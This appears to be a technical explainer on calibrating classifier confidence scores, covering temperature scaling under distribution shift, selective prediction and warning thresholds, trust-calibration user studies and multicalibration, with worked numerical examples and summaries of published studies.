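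The measurements fit this rule fairly well. Correction helped the newer networks on ordinary images and at severities 1 and 2, but the benefit shrank sharply as the shift grew. It helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but raised its ECE on ImageNet-A, even though the uncorrected network was still underconfident there. ResNet and the Vision Transformer, which started out overconfident, improved on both datasets.

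This is a weak argument for leaving a network underconfident. The amount of underconfidence is an unplanned result of training, and it makes the scores too low on ordinary inputs. Even after correction, the newer networks had a lower ECE under severe shift than the older ones, so correcting ConvNeXt may still be better than using an older network. The more flexible corrections also lost their advantage as the shift grew. At severity 5, temperature scaling gave the Vision Transformer a lower ECE than isotonic regression or splines did.

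The protection also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues trained the networks further on images of skin lesions. They applied 15 corruptions, some specific to medical images, such as black corners. ECE now rose with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from the training, particularly pretraining on many similar images, and not from the architecture. A hospital that adapts such a network to its own scans therefore cannot assume that it will keep this robustness.

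### Temperature scaling and ensembles on cloudy satellite images

Lehmann and colleagues compared temperature scaling with ensembles on images with artificial clouds, which covered about 20% of the image at severity 1 and all of it at severity 5. They tested 16 frozen image encoders on four classification datasets and trained only a last layer for each. They fitted each temperature once, on 400 clear images, because a developer would not usually have labelled cloudy ones. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5.

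Each method's effect is its ECE minus the uncorrected ECE, so a negative number is an improvement. The last four rows of the table cover the 15 encoders tested with both methods.

| Cloud severity | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected ECE, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Uncorrected ECE, encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
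| Average change from temperature scaling | −0.003 | +0.006 | +0.010 |
| Encoders improved by temperature scaling | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Average change from a five-member ensemble | −0.015 | −0.024 | −0.034 |
| Encoders improved by the ensemble | 11 | 11 | 9 |

On clear images, the average ECE was below 0.04 for both groups of encoders. Under clouds at severity 5, the errors were at least ten times as large, and neither method reduced them much. Temperature scaling had almost no effect on average and slightly worsened calibration at the higher severities.

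The effect on some individual encoders was larger than the average. Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated encoder at severity 3, with an uncorrected ECE of 0.09, and temperature scaling raised this by 0.069. Almost all the encoders were overconfident under clouds, and a temperature can worsen overconfidence only by raising the scores. The last layers whose calibration got worse had therefore probably been underconfident on clear images, as EVA was on ImageNet.

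The ensembles' advantage is uneven too. Three encoders account for most of the average improvement at severity 5, and the other twelve improved by only 0.004 on average. Lehmann and colleagues also trained the ensemble members with a different optimizer from the single last layer, so some of the improvement may come from the optimizer rather than averaging. The members of each ensemble share a frozen encoder, which makes this a weaker test of ensembling than the fully separate networks used in 2019.

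Temperature scaling looks better when measured by log loss, which it improves on average even at severity 5. But nearly all of that improvement comes from one encoder, Prithvi, whose log loss fell by 4.9.

Lehmann and colleagues tried a third method, which replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process. It roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Like an underconfident network, it achieved part of its robustness by giving less accurate scores on ordinary inputs.

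In this study, unlike that of Minderer and colleagues, the ranking of encoders by ECE on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under clouds (the rank correlation at severity 3 was 0.07). One likely reason is that the encoders' ECEs on clear images were close together, all between 0.02 and 0.064. Three of the four test sets also had only about 1,000 images, so chance could easily change the order.

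### Fitting the temperature on varied data

If a developer expects blurred images, the simplest remedy is to blur some of the held-out images before fitting T. This takes almost no extra work because the labels stay the same. The remedy relies on the artificial changes resembling the real ones and being mixed in realistic proportions.

For network A, fitting the temperature on an equal mix of ordinary and blurred images gives a value of about 2.4. Confidence is then 0.86 on ordinary images, 4 points too low, and 0.80 on blurred ones, 5 points too high. With a temperature fitted on ordinary images alone, confidence matched accuracy on those images but was 9 points too high on blurred ones. By fitting on varied data, the developer deliberately accepts some underconfidence on ordinary images to reduce overconfidence on blurred ones.

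A single temperature cannot be right at every severity of corruption, even if it is fitted on many kinds of corruption. The label smoothing results of Minderer and colleagues support this indirectly, since the best amount of smoothing before recalibration also varied with severity. None of the four studies above tested fitting a temperature on corrupted data, because all of them used unaltered data for the fit.

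### Adjusting the temperature from unlabelled inputs

New inputs usually arrive long before their labels. If the new population differs only in its mix of familiar inputs, a developer can reweight the held-out data to match it without waiting for the labels. In the example with sharp and blurred images, the developer could see from the unlabelled inputs that half are now blurred. Giving each blurred held-out image a weight of 2 and each sharp one a weight of 2/3 would then produce the correct accuracy of 85%. This method assumes that accuracy on each kind of input has not changed and that the held-out data contain every kind. It cannot correct the scores for cloudy images if all the held-out images are clear.

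Another approach is to estimate the network's accuracy on the new inputs and choose the temperature that makes average confidence equal the estimate. For network A on blurred images, an estimate of 0.75 would give the right temperature, 3.0. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make this estimate using CLIP, a large general model that matches images to descriptions.

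1. Run the classifier and CLIP on the unlabelled images, and fit a temperature to CLIP's scores so that its probabilities are as similar as possible to the classifier's.
2. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Measure how closely the classifier agrees with this average. Count an answer as wrong if the agreement is below a threshold set on labelled held-out images.

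The estimated error rate differed from the true one by 6.53 percentage points on average, compared with 6.72 for the best competing method. The difference was 7.32 points with SigLIP, another general model. The method's lead is small, and it had the best result on only 6 of 18 datasets.

An average error of 6.5 points is small compared with the miscalibration under heavy cloud, but for network A it would be little better than the 9 points that the old temperature leaves. Under a mild shift, the adjustment could easily make the scores worse. Li and colleagues estimate accuracy but do not test the second step, recalibrating the classifier. They also assume that the classes and the relation between images and labels stay the same. Their tests include satellite images but no medical scans, where a general model may help less. CLIP's temperature is fitted to the classifier's own probabilities,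 so the classifier's overconfidence can affect the estimate.

### Refitting on fresh labels

Refitting on newly labelled cases requires the fewest assumptions. Ovadia and colleagues note that with enough independent labelled samples from the new population, a developer could measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in that population and adjust the scores. The labels have to come from a representative sample of current cases, which is hard to ensure if warnings influence which cases people submit or check. The population also has to stay the same long enough for the new fit to be useful. If biopsy results take weeks, the temperature is always fitted to cases that are weeks old.

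Fitting a temperature takes fewer labels than fitting the more flexible corrections, but a handful is not enough. With 100 labelled blurred images, network A's measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points (the true accuracy is 75%), and the fitted temperature would typically fall between 2.5 and 3.8. With 1,000 images, the fitted temperature would typically fall between 2.8 and 3.2.

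When these conditions hold, refitting is ordinary recalibration, and how well it works depends on the data. In Hekler and colleagues' medical tests, where the held-out images came from the same dataset as the test images, corrections helped about as much on skin lesions as on everyday photographs, but less on breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable on all four, whereas isotonic regression and splines had done better on ImageNet. A hospital with a few hundred fresh labels therefore has good reason to refit only the temperature, and to set some labels aside to check whether the new scores are better than the old ones.

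## Using a confidence score to decide when to warn

A system can use its confidence scores to decide which answers to flag with a warning, so that the user checks those and accepts the rest. Researchers study the same decision under the name "selective prediction", in which a system answers only when its confidence is high and passes the other cases to a person.

### The threshold that follows from the costs

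Suppose that checking an answer costs c, that an uncaught error costs e, and that a warned user always checks and catches the error. If an answer is right with probability p, warning costs c and staying silent costs (1 − p)e on average. The system should therefore warn when

1 − p > c/e.

With c = 1 and e = 20, it should warn whenever p is below 0.95. This threshold depends on the assumptions. For example, it drops to 0.90 if checking catches only half of the errors.

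If some errors do more harm than others, the top-class confidence is not enough to decide when to warn. Suppose a network gives "harmless mole" a probability of 0.96, melanoma 0.01 and other conditions 0.03. If a missed melanoma has a loss of 200 and any other error a loss of 20, staying silent has an average loss of 2.6, so the system should warn even though its confidence is above 0.95.

The rule works only if the score equals the actual probability of being right. For example, in a two-class network whose correct temperature is 2, a raw confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a logit gap of 4.6, and halving the gap gives a corrected confidence of 0.91. The uncorrected system gives no warning, which costs 1.8 on average, when a check would cost 1. The table extends this example to 1,000 invented answers.

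| Answers | Raw confidence | Corrected confidence | Errors | Cost if silent | Cost if warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 6 | 120 | 600 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 27 | 540 | 300 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 25 | 500 | 100 |

With raw scores, the system warns only on the last group, for a total penalty of 760. With corrected scores, it also warns on the middle group, which lowers the total to 520. Warning on every answer would give a total penalty of 1,000.

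### Moving the threshold instead of correcting the scores

A developer can also get those warnings without temperature scaling, by moving the threshold. With two classes, confidence rises with the logit gap at any temperature, so scaling never changes how cases rank by confidence.

| Cost of an error relative to a check | Threshold on corrected scores | Equivalent threshold on raw scores |
|---|---|---|
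| 5 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

Finding the right threshold for the raw scores takes labelled held-out data, just as fitting a temperature does. But one temperature corrects the scores for use with every cost ratio, whereas a raw-score threshold has to be tuned again when the ratio changes.

A fixed threshold on uncorrected scores can perform poorly even when the scores rank cases well. Deußer and colleagues tested the language model Jev on 116 prompts, some of which contained instructions meant to hijack a model. Jev almost always assigned these prompts a higher probability of being an attack than the harmless ones, but a threshold of 0.5 caught only half of them, with no false alarms. On a set of unfair contract clauses, tuning the thresholds on 1,000 other examples raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to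 0.75.

A system can also warn on a fixed share of cases, such as the 5% with the lowest confidence. This rule uses only the order of the scores, so temperature scaling has no effect on it when there are two classes. But the chosen share may not be the one that minimizes the cost. For the 1,000 answers above, the best share is 40%, and warning on only the lowest 5% would cost 960 on average.

### When a temperature changes the order of cases

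With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two cases gets the warning. Let gₖ be the largest logit minus the logit of class k. The confidence is then

1 / (1 + sum over the other classes of exp(−gₖ/T)).

Here are two cases from an invented network with 101 classes.

| Case | Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 and 99 at −20 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
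| B | 7 and 100 at 0 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

If the system may warn on only one of the two cases, it warns on A at T = 1 and on B at T = 2. The switch happens at a temperature of about 1.09. Case A has one strong competing class, while B has 100 weak ones. At T = 1, each of B's competing classes has a probability of 0.0008, for a total of 0.08, but at T = 2 their total rises to 0.75.

At very low temperatures, ranking cases by confidence is the same as ranking them by the gap between the two largest logits, because the other logits have almost no effect. At very high temperatures, the ranking approaches the one given by the largest logit minus the average logit. Which ranking is better at identifying errors depends on the network and the data.

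Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a three-class example in which temperature scaling reverses the confidence ranking of two cases. They argue that such flips are rare because two cases have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't establish that flips are rare, because a pair changes order whenever one of those temperatures lies between 1 and the fitted temperature, and how often that happens has to be measured.

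### Correct values and a good ranking

A useful warning system needs a confidence score that is calibrated at the warning threshold and ranks wrong answers below right ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) uses two imaginary stock-market models to distinguish the two requirements. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The costs in the table again assume c = 1 and e = 20.

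| Model | ECE | AUROC | Cost per answer, raw scores | Cost per answer, recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With raw scores, the system warns on all of model B's answers because both of B's scores are below 0.95. Recalibration changes 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0, so the system warns on every wrong answer and no correct ones. Recalibration doesn't help with model A because its constant score is already calibrated.

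Sufficiently good probabilities would meet both requirements. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, cite Chow's rule, by which the top-class confidence is the best possible score for selecting answers if the softmax probabilities equal the true class probabilities for every input. Calibration is a weaker condition because it concerns only the average accuracy of inputs with the same score. The ranking is part of what the Brier score's refinement term measures.

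### Training methods that improve calibration but worsen the ranking

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods meant to improve calibration also help find errors. They used five such training methods, including mixup, label smoothing and focal loss, to train four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The table gives averages over three runs of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

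| Training method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.1% | 0.908 |
| Mixup | 3.0% | 0.869 |
| Focal loss | 1.6% | 0.907 |
| SAM | 1.9% | 0.937 |
| Weight averaging | 1.3% | 0.937 |
| SAM and weight averaging | 0.5% | 0.938 |

Mixup reduced the ECE but made errors harder to find. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC the most, to 0.819. On CIFAR-100, the same network's AUROC fell less, from 0.850 to 0.840 with mixup and to 0.829 with label smoothing. The ImageNet results showed a similar pattern.

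A training method can reduce overconfidence by lowering the confidence of wrong answers or by lowering the confidence of all answers. Zhu and colleagues found that mixup and label smoothing also made right answers underconfident. With label smoothing, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped more, so no threshold could separate them as well as before.

Their broader claim that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for finding errors is strongest for label smoothing. Focal loss cut the ECE in the table by more than half and barely changed AUROC, although it lowered the AUROC of a wide ResNet from 0.932 to 0.919.

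Calibration and ranking can also improve together. SAM, the optimizer that favors flat regions of the loss, improved both, as did averaging the weights from several points in a training run. Zhu and colleagues also found that in ordinary training the AUROC peaked early and then fell while accuracy kept rising, so stopping at the peak would give a better ranking but a less accurate network. Both methods largely avoided this conflict.

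### Why studies disagree about temperature scaling

Zhu and colleagues also tested temperature scaling. Fitting the temperature on held-out data made the ranking slightly worse, and even choosing it on the test images brought only a negligible improvement. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) repeats the conclusion that many popular calibration methods, including corrections applied after training, make errors harder to detect.

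Galil and colleagues tested 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that temperature scaling improved the AUROC of most of the classifiers, and they recommend it for ranking predictions as well as for calibration.

The direction of the correction probably explains much of this disagreement. In the study of the 523 classifiers, those whose AUROC improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. Zhu and colleagues trained conventional networks, which are usually overconfident and need a temperature above 1. Their ResNet had an ECE of 15.7% on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues do not report the fitted temperatures, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits both sets of results.

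The number of classes probably matters too. In a network with 1,000 classes, the combined probability of many unlikely classes can change how cases rank by confidence, as it did for case B. Lowering the temperature reduces the influence of these classes, which may help if their combined probability has little to do with whether the answer is right. CIFAR-10 has only nine competing classes, and with just two classes in total, changing the temperature cannot alter the ranking.

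Temperature scaling is therefore a poor way to improve the ranking of an overconfident network, the kind Guo and colleagues designed it for, though it can still make the confidence scores correct at the threshold. ECE is also a poor substitute for measuring the ranking directly. Across all 523 classifiers, a lower ECE tended to go with a higher AUROC (rank correlation −0.44). The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets, but +0.76 among 28 models from the XCiT family of transformers, where the better calibrated models were worse at ranking their errors.

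### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot compare real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Suppose a network is right on 90% of cases. With a perfect ranking, warning on 10% of cases would flag every error. Warning on 5% would flag only half of the errors, and accuracy on the other 95% of cases would be 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%. The gap between the ideal classifier and the real one is this ideal accuracy minus the network's actual accuracy on cases without a warning.

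They derive an upper limit on the gap from five sources of error, each with its own remedies.

| Source of the gap | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Inputs that are ambiguous for any classifier | Additional or repeated labels |
| A network too simple for the task | A larger network |
| Confidence scores in the wrong order | Ensembles, or scores that use the network's internal features |
| Chance in a limited sample | More held-out data |
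| Imperfect training and distribution shift | Training or reweighting for the new inputs |

The sources can interact, since a larger network may be more accurate and also rank its answers better, so the limit doesn't divide the gap exactly into five parts. It does show what a recalibration function can change. A function that always rises with the confidence keeps the answers in the same order, so the gap stays the same.

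Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a wide ResNet, each trained with five random seeds. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left the gap largely unchanged, while ensembles of five networks narrowed it the most. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's 2025 doctoral thesis, makes the stronger claim that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. Rabanser and Papernot's weaker claim, that calibration has a limited effect, fits the evidence from ImageNet better.

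Rabanser and Papernot also conclude that meaningful improvements need information beyond the logits. But Cattelan and Silva improved the ranking of many networks with the logits alone. Their study of 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers included EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network that was unusually bad at ranking its own errors. Its error rate never fell below 5%, however few of its most confident answers they kept. They replaced its confidence with another score:

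1. Subtract the average logit from every logit.
2. Divide the results by their overall size, computed with a formula that has one adjustable setting.
3. Use the largest resulting number as the score.

With this score, the error rate was 2% on the most confident 55.3% of answers. The best Vision Transformer in the comparison had the same error rate on its most confident 61.9%, using its ordinary confidence score. Across the 84 networks, a simple score of this kind reduced a normalized measure of ranking error by up to 62%. Tuning the score required at most one labelled image per class. After tuning, a network's accuracy almost entirely determined how well its score could be used to select answers.

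The new score is not a probability, so a developer cannot compare it directly with the 0.95 threshold. The developer must first fit an increasing function that converts the score to the probability that the answer is right. This function keeps the improved order, so a developer can choose a score for its ranking and calibrate it afterwards.

A system may have to warn often even when its confidence scores rank its answers well. In a study by Galil and colleagues, the best Vision Transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of ImageNet answers in which it was most confident. A system that needs this accuracy when it gives no warning would have to warn on more than half of all cases.

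Rankings also get worse when the inputs change. The AUROC of Zhu and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet fell from 0.908 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 0.795 on corrupted ones. When the network was trained with SAM and weight averaging, it fell from 0.938 to 0.847. Refitting the temperature on labels for the changed inputs can correct the average confidence, but most of the loss in ranking would remain.

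### Selective prediction in intensive care

It can be hard to judge a warning system from summary measures, as a study of intensive care patients shows. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that estimate the probability of each of 25 medical conditions from patient records, chest X-rays or both. A model withholds a prediction when the estimated probability is too close to 0.5.

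Here the AUROC measures how often a patient with a condition gets a higher probability than a patient without it. The selective AUROC measures this only for predictions the model does not withhold, averaged over different thresholds. MedFuse is a network that combines records and X-rays.

| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4% |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4% |
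| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1% |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0% |
| MedFuse with extra weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9% |

For the first three models, withholding the uncertain predictions lowered the AUROC. Temperature scaling changed neither AUROC value, as expected for yes/no predictions. Training with extra weight on patients with a rare condition raised the selective AUROC but more than doubled the ECE.

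Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to severe miscalibration that differs between classes and does not show up in the overall ECE. They also conclude that combining records and X-rays substantially degrades selective prediction, but in these averages MedFuse has a higher selective AUROC than either single-source model.

A lower selective AUROC does not by itself show that a model is miscalibrated. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give a rare condition probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40 in three equally large groups of patients. The model withholds the 0.40 group first, because that probability is closest to 0.5. The AUROC then falls from 0.79 to 0.68, because the patients in that group were the easiest to tell apart from the rest. But the share of correct yes/no answers rises from 83% to 94%, which is what the warnings were meant to achieve.

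Extra weight on rare conditions can reverse this effect, even though it adds no information about the patients. If the weighting multiplies the odds by six, the three probabilities become 0.11, 0.40 and 0.80. The model now withholds the middle group, and the AUROC among the rest is 0.79, even though the probabilities are no longer calibrated. This pattern matches the table, but it does not prove that the real models behaved this way.

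Measuring calibration within each class has a similar problem, because it groups patients by whether they actually have the condition. In the example, the calibrated model answers "no" for every patient, so its accuracy among those who have the condition is zero. A hospital choosing a warning threshold would learn more from the number of cases the model misses without a warning, counted separately for each condition.

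## Calibration among the cases that trigger a warning

A user who sees a warning needs a score that is right for that kind of case, so the scores have to match accuracy among the warned cases as well as overall. This follows automatically if the scores are calibrated at every value and the system decides whether to warn from the score alone. Take all the answers with a score of 0.80, of which 80% are right. The system warns on all of them or on none, so if it warns, 80% of the warned answers are right too. The same holds if it warns on a random half of them. In symbols,

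P(correct | score = p, warned) = P(correct | score = p) = p.

In practice, scores are only approximately calibrated, and some systems use more than the score to decide when to warn.

### A small average error in a small group

After temperature scaling, most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 had an ECE of about 0.01 to 0.02. An ECE of 0.01 sounds negligible, but if the system warns on 5% of cases, all of the error may sit among them. The mean gap between score and accuracy in the warned group is then 0.01/0.05, or 0.20. In general,

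mean gap among warned cases ≤ ECE / share of cases warned.

For example, out of 1,000 answers, the 950 without a warning might be perfectly calibrated, while the 50 with a warning each have a score of 0.70 but only 25 are right. The decision to warn would still be correct. But the score would mislead a doctor who reads it, and a hospital that sends only answers with scores below 0.60 to a second doctor would send none of the 50.

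Temperature scaling does little to prevent this. In a two-class network, the fit weights each error by the gap between the two logits, which is 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.41 at 0.60. An error of one percentage point at 0.99 therefore counts about eleven times as much as the same error at 0.60. Confident answers are usually also far more common, so the fit depends mainly on cases that never trigger a warning.

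The error is also hard to measure. A held-out set of 5,000 cases gives an overall accuracy of 90% to within about 0.8 percentage points (a 95% interval), but it contains only 250 warned cases if the system warns on 5%. If about half of the warned answers are right, their accuracy is known only to within about 6 points. Narrowing this to 2 points takes about 2,400 warned cases, or 48,000 held-out cases drawn at random. When the warning depends only on the score, a developer can avoid most of this labelling by running the network on unlabelled inputs and labelling only those that trigger a warning.

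### Systems that warn when they infer over-trust

Many users already doubt a low-confidence answer, so warning them may be pointless. Some researchers have therefore built systems that intervene only when a user seems to rely on the AI too much or too little. These systems must estimate the AI's reliability and infer the user's reliance from behaviour.

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, infer over-trust when a user leaves a task to the AI even though the user would be more likely to get it right. They tested this in an online drone simulator. At each checkpoint on a road, participants either looked for potholes themselves or left it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm reduced this to 50%. The experimenters set both figures, so no classifier estimated the drone's reliability.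 They also assumed, correctly, that people would do better than the drone in the storm. During the storm, the system warned participants who chose the drone if they had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints.

Of the 194 participants, 116 inspected enough checkpoints for the analysis. Without warnings, participants did only 22% of the inspections themselves in the storm, even though the screen always showed the drone's current reliability. The share was 63% with the written warning "This choice might not be a good idea", and 37% to 42% with a warning sign, a falling tone or an animated drone. The group with the written warning got 72% of the inspections right, compared with 60% without warnings, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

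*Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) describes Pred-RC, a system that uses a real classifier, a ResNet-18. Participants saw images of five distorted characters and chose whether to type the characters themselves or leave them to the network. For each image, Pred-RC decided whether to show the network's confidence.

1. Calculate the confidence from the product of the network's top probabilities for the five characters, and convert it into a probability of success with a logistic regression.
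2. Predict how likely the user is to leave this image to the AI, both with and without the confidence on the screen. A second network makes this prediction from the image and the user's earlier choices.
3. Show the confidence if doing so should bring the user's reliance closer to the probability of success by more than a set margin.

In a test, 52 participants made about equally good choices whether Pred-RC showed them few confidence scores or many. When the system showed scores at random instead, their choices got worse as it showed fewer.

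Fukuchi and Yamada do not report checking whether the probability of success matched the network's accuracy, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. They fitted the regression on training data, where networks tend to be more accurate than on new images. They also chose the experiment's images so that the AI would be right half the time, and this mix may differ from the one used to fit the regression. Users never saw the probability of success, because the unconverted confidence had guided people's choices better in a pilot study.

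In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated how likely the user was to be right and compared this with the AI's confidence. The task was to guess from five facts, such as age and occupation, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was a real logistic regression model, but they selected the cases so that its confidence would match its accuracy. In each batch of 20 cases, ten had an average confidence of 0.6, and the AI was right on six of them. The other ten had an average of 0.8, and it was right on eight.

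Researchers estimated a user's chance of being right by fitting decision rules to the user's first 20 answers, letting the user revise the rules, and applying them to the ten most similar people in the training data. One design showed the user this estimate alongside the AI's. When the user was estimated to be more likely to be right than the AI, a second design asked for the user's answer before revealing the AI's, and a third hid the AI's answer. Participants made the right decision in 75.4% to 76.7% of cases with these designs, compared with 72.0% when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Only the improvement from asking for the user's answer first was statistically significant.

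*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a testbed that monitors users' trust in a chatbot during hiring, financial and legal tasks. The system's estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness starts at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on MMLU exam questions, and changes only when a researcher marks an event in the conversation as good or bad. The system infers over-trust when its estimate of the user's trust exceeds the trustworthiness estimate by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task.

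In sessions with 15 participants, 55 of the 144 recorded steps counted as over-trust. The trust estimate did not change on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where the system showed only its standard warning. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot assess how accurate the detection is, because researchers assigned the values for the chatbot. The starting value is also a poor guide to the answers in a session, because performance on exam questions may differ greatly from performance on legal evidence.

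### When over-trusted answers are less accurate than their score

None of these studies compared a recalibrated score with accuracy among the cases where the system inferred over-trust. The two can differ widely, as in this invented example with 1,000 answers that all have a score of 0.90.

| Answers | Number | Right | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users over-trust the AI | 200 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
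| All others | 800 | 750 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The score is perfectly calibrated overall but 15 percentage points too high for the 200 answers that users over-trust. This could happen if some feature of an image leads the network to a wrong answer and also makes that answer convincing to people. Suppose an uncaught error costs eight times as much as a check, so that a warning is worthwhile when the probability of a correct answer is below 0.875. A system that compares the score with this threshold would give no warning for the 200 answers. Leaving them unchecked would cost, on average, twice as much as checking them.

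Overall calibration gives little protection if the group is small. When the trigger selects a share q of the answers with score s, their accuracy can be as low as

1 − (1 − s)/q.

In the example, the error rate among the 200 over-trusted answers could be as high as 0.50, if they included all 100 errors. If the trigger selected 10% of the answers or fewer, all of the selected answers could be wrong.

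The score remains right in the selected group if

P(correct | score, trigger) = P(correct | score).

This means that, given the score, correctness is independent of whether the trigger fires. For scores that are calibrated at every value, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

The drone experiment probably meets the condition, because the drone's error rate depended only on the weather and participants saw the close-up of the road only after they had chosen. Pred-RC is more likely to violate it. Its classifier was trained on only two of the four image collections in the test, so its accuracy depended on the kind of image. Of the 45 participants who left comments, 21 said they had used visual features such as a blue background to decide when to rely on the AI. The network that predicts reliance also takes the image as input, so the trigger may contain information about correctness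 that the confidence lacks.

In the study by Ma and colleagues, confidence matched accuracy over groups of ten cases, but this does not ensure a match in smaller selections. A group of ten with an average confidence of 0.8 would contain two wrong answers. If four of those cases triggered a warning, including both wrong ones, accuracy among the four would be 50%.

A good detector of over-trust tends to make confidence scores miscalibrated among the cases it flags. An ideal detector would trigger a warning only when a user is about to accept a wrong answer, so any score above zero would be too high in those cases. A trigger that predicts errors is useful, but the developer should also use it to calculate the score.

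The condition is more plausible when over-trust comes from a user's habits and cases reach users at random. A hurried doctor may accept every answer the AI gives, whatever the scan shows. But if hurried doctors mostly work at night, when the scans are harder to read, over-trust again becomes a sign that the AI is more likely to be wrong.

A developer can test the condition by labelling some of the cases that trigger the warning. With 200 labels and a true accuracy of 0.90, chance typically moves the observed accuracy by about 2 points. The 15-point gap in the example would be clear, but a 4-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance.

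### What the remedies guarantee

Some methods are designed to give reliable output on the cases that trigger a warning, and others on the remaining cases.

| Method | Cases it protects | Guarantee | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration within the warned group | Warned cases | Correct scores with enough data, if the correction function fits | Hundreds of warned cases or more |
| Multicalibration | Every group on a list | Gap below a chosen tolerance in all but very small groups, with enough data | Depends mainly on the smallest group |
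| Calibrated selective classification | Cases the system accepts | None for calibration | Thousands in the published tests |
| Selective recalibration | Cases the system accepts | None for calibration | Typically hundreds to a few thousand |
| Selection-conditional conformal prediction | Warned cases | The output set contains the true class at a chosen rate | At least 9 warned cases for a rate of 90% |

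All of these guarantees assume that later cases resemble the held-out ones.

The most direct way to recalibrate scores for cases that trigger a warning is to fit a separate correction on held-out cases of the same kind. In the invented example, this correction would lower the score of the over-trusted answers from 0.90 to 0.75, and a second correction would raise the score of the others to 0.94. With 200 labelled cases in the warned group, the corrected score has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With few labels, it may be best to fit a single number for the group.

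If the trigger depends on users' behaviour, the held-out cases have to come from sessions in which people used the system, because a stored set of labelled images does not show which cases would have set off the trigger. Changing the trigger changes which cases produce a warning, so the recalibration has to be fitted again.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed multicalibration in 2018. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. The list might include age groups, hospitals and the cases that trigger a warning.

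1. Choose a tolerance, such as 0.05.
2. Find a group and a range of scores where the average score differs from the accuracy by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift the scores of those cases by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such group and range remain.

The shifts must be repeated because correcting one group can worsen the calibration of an overlapping group. But the procedure must end, because shifting a share μ of all cases by their average gap δ lowers the Brier score by μδ², and the Brier score cannot fall below zero. In the invented example, correcting the over-trusted answers lowers it by 0.2 × 0.15², or 0.0045. The correction also removes part of the refinement error, because answers that used to share a score of 0.90 now have different scores.

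The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the groups get smaller. Detecting a 5-point gap takes roughly 400 cases in a given group and score range. If such cases make up 1% of the total, the developer needs about 40,000 held-out cases drawn at random. Multicalibration also does not protect groups missing from the list. To protect over-trusted cases, the system must check whether the trigger has fired before calculating the score.

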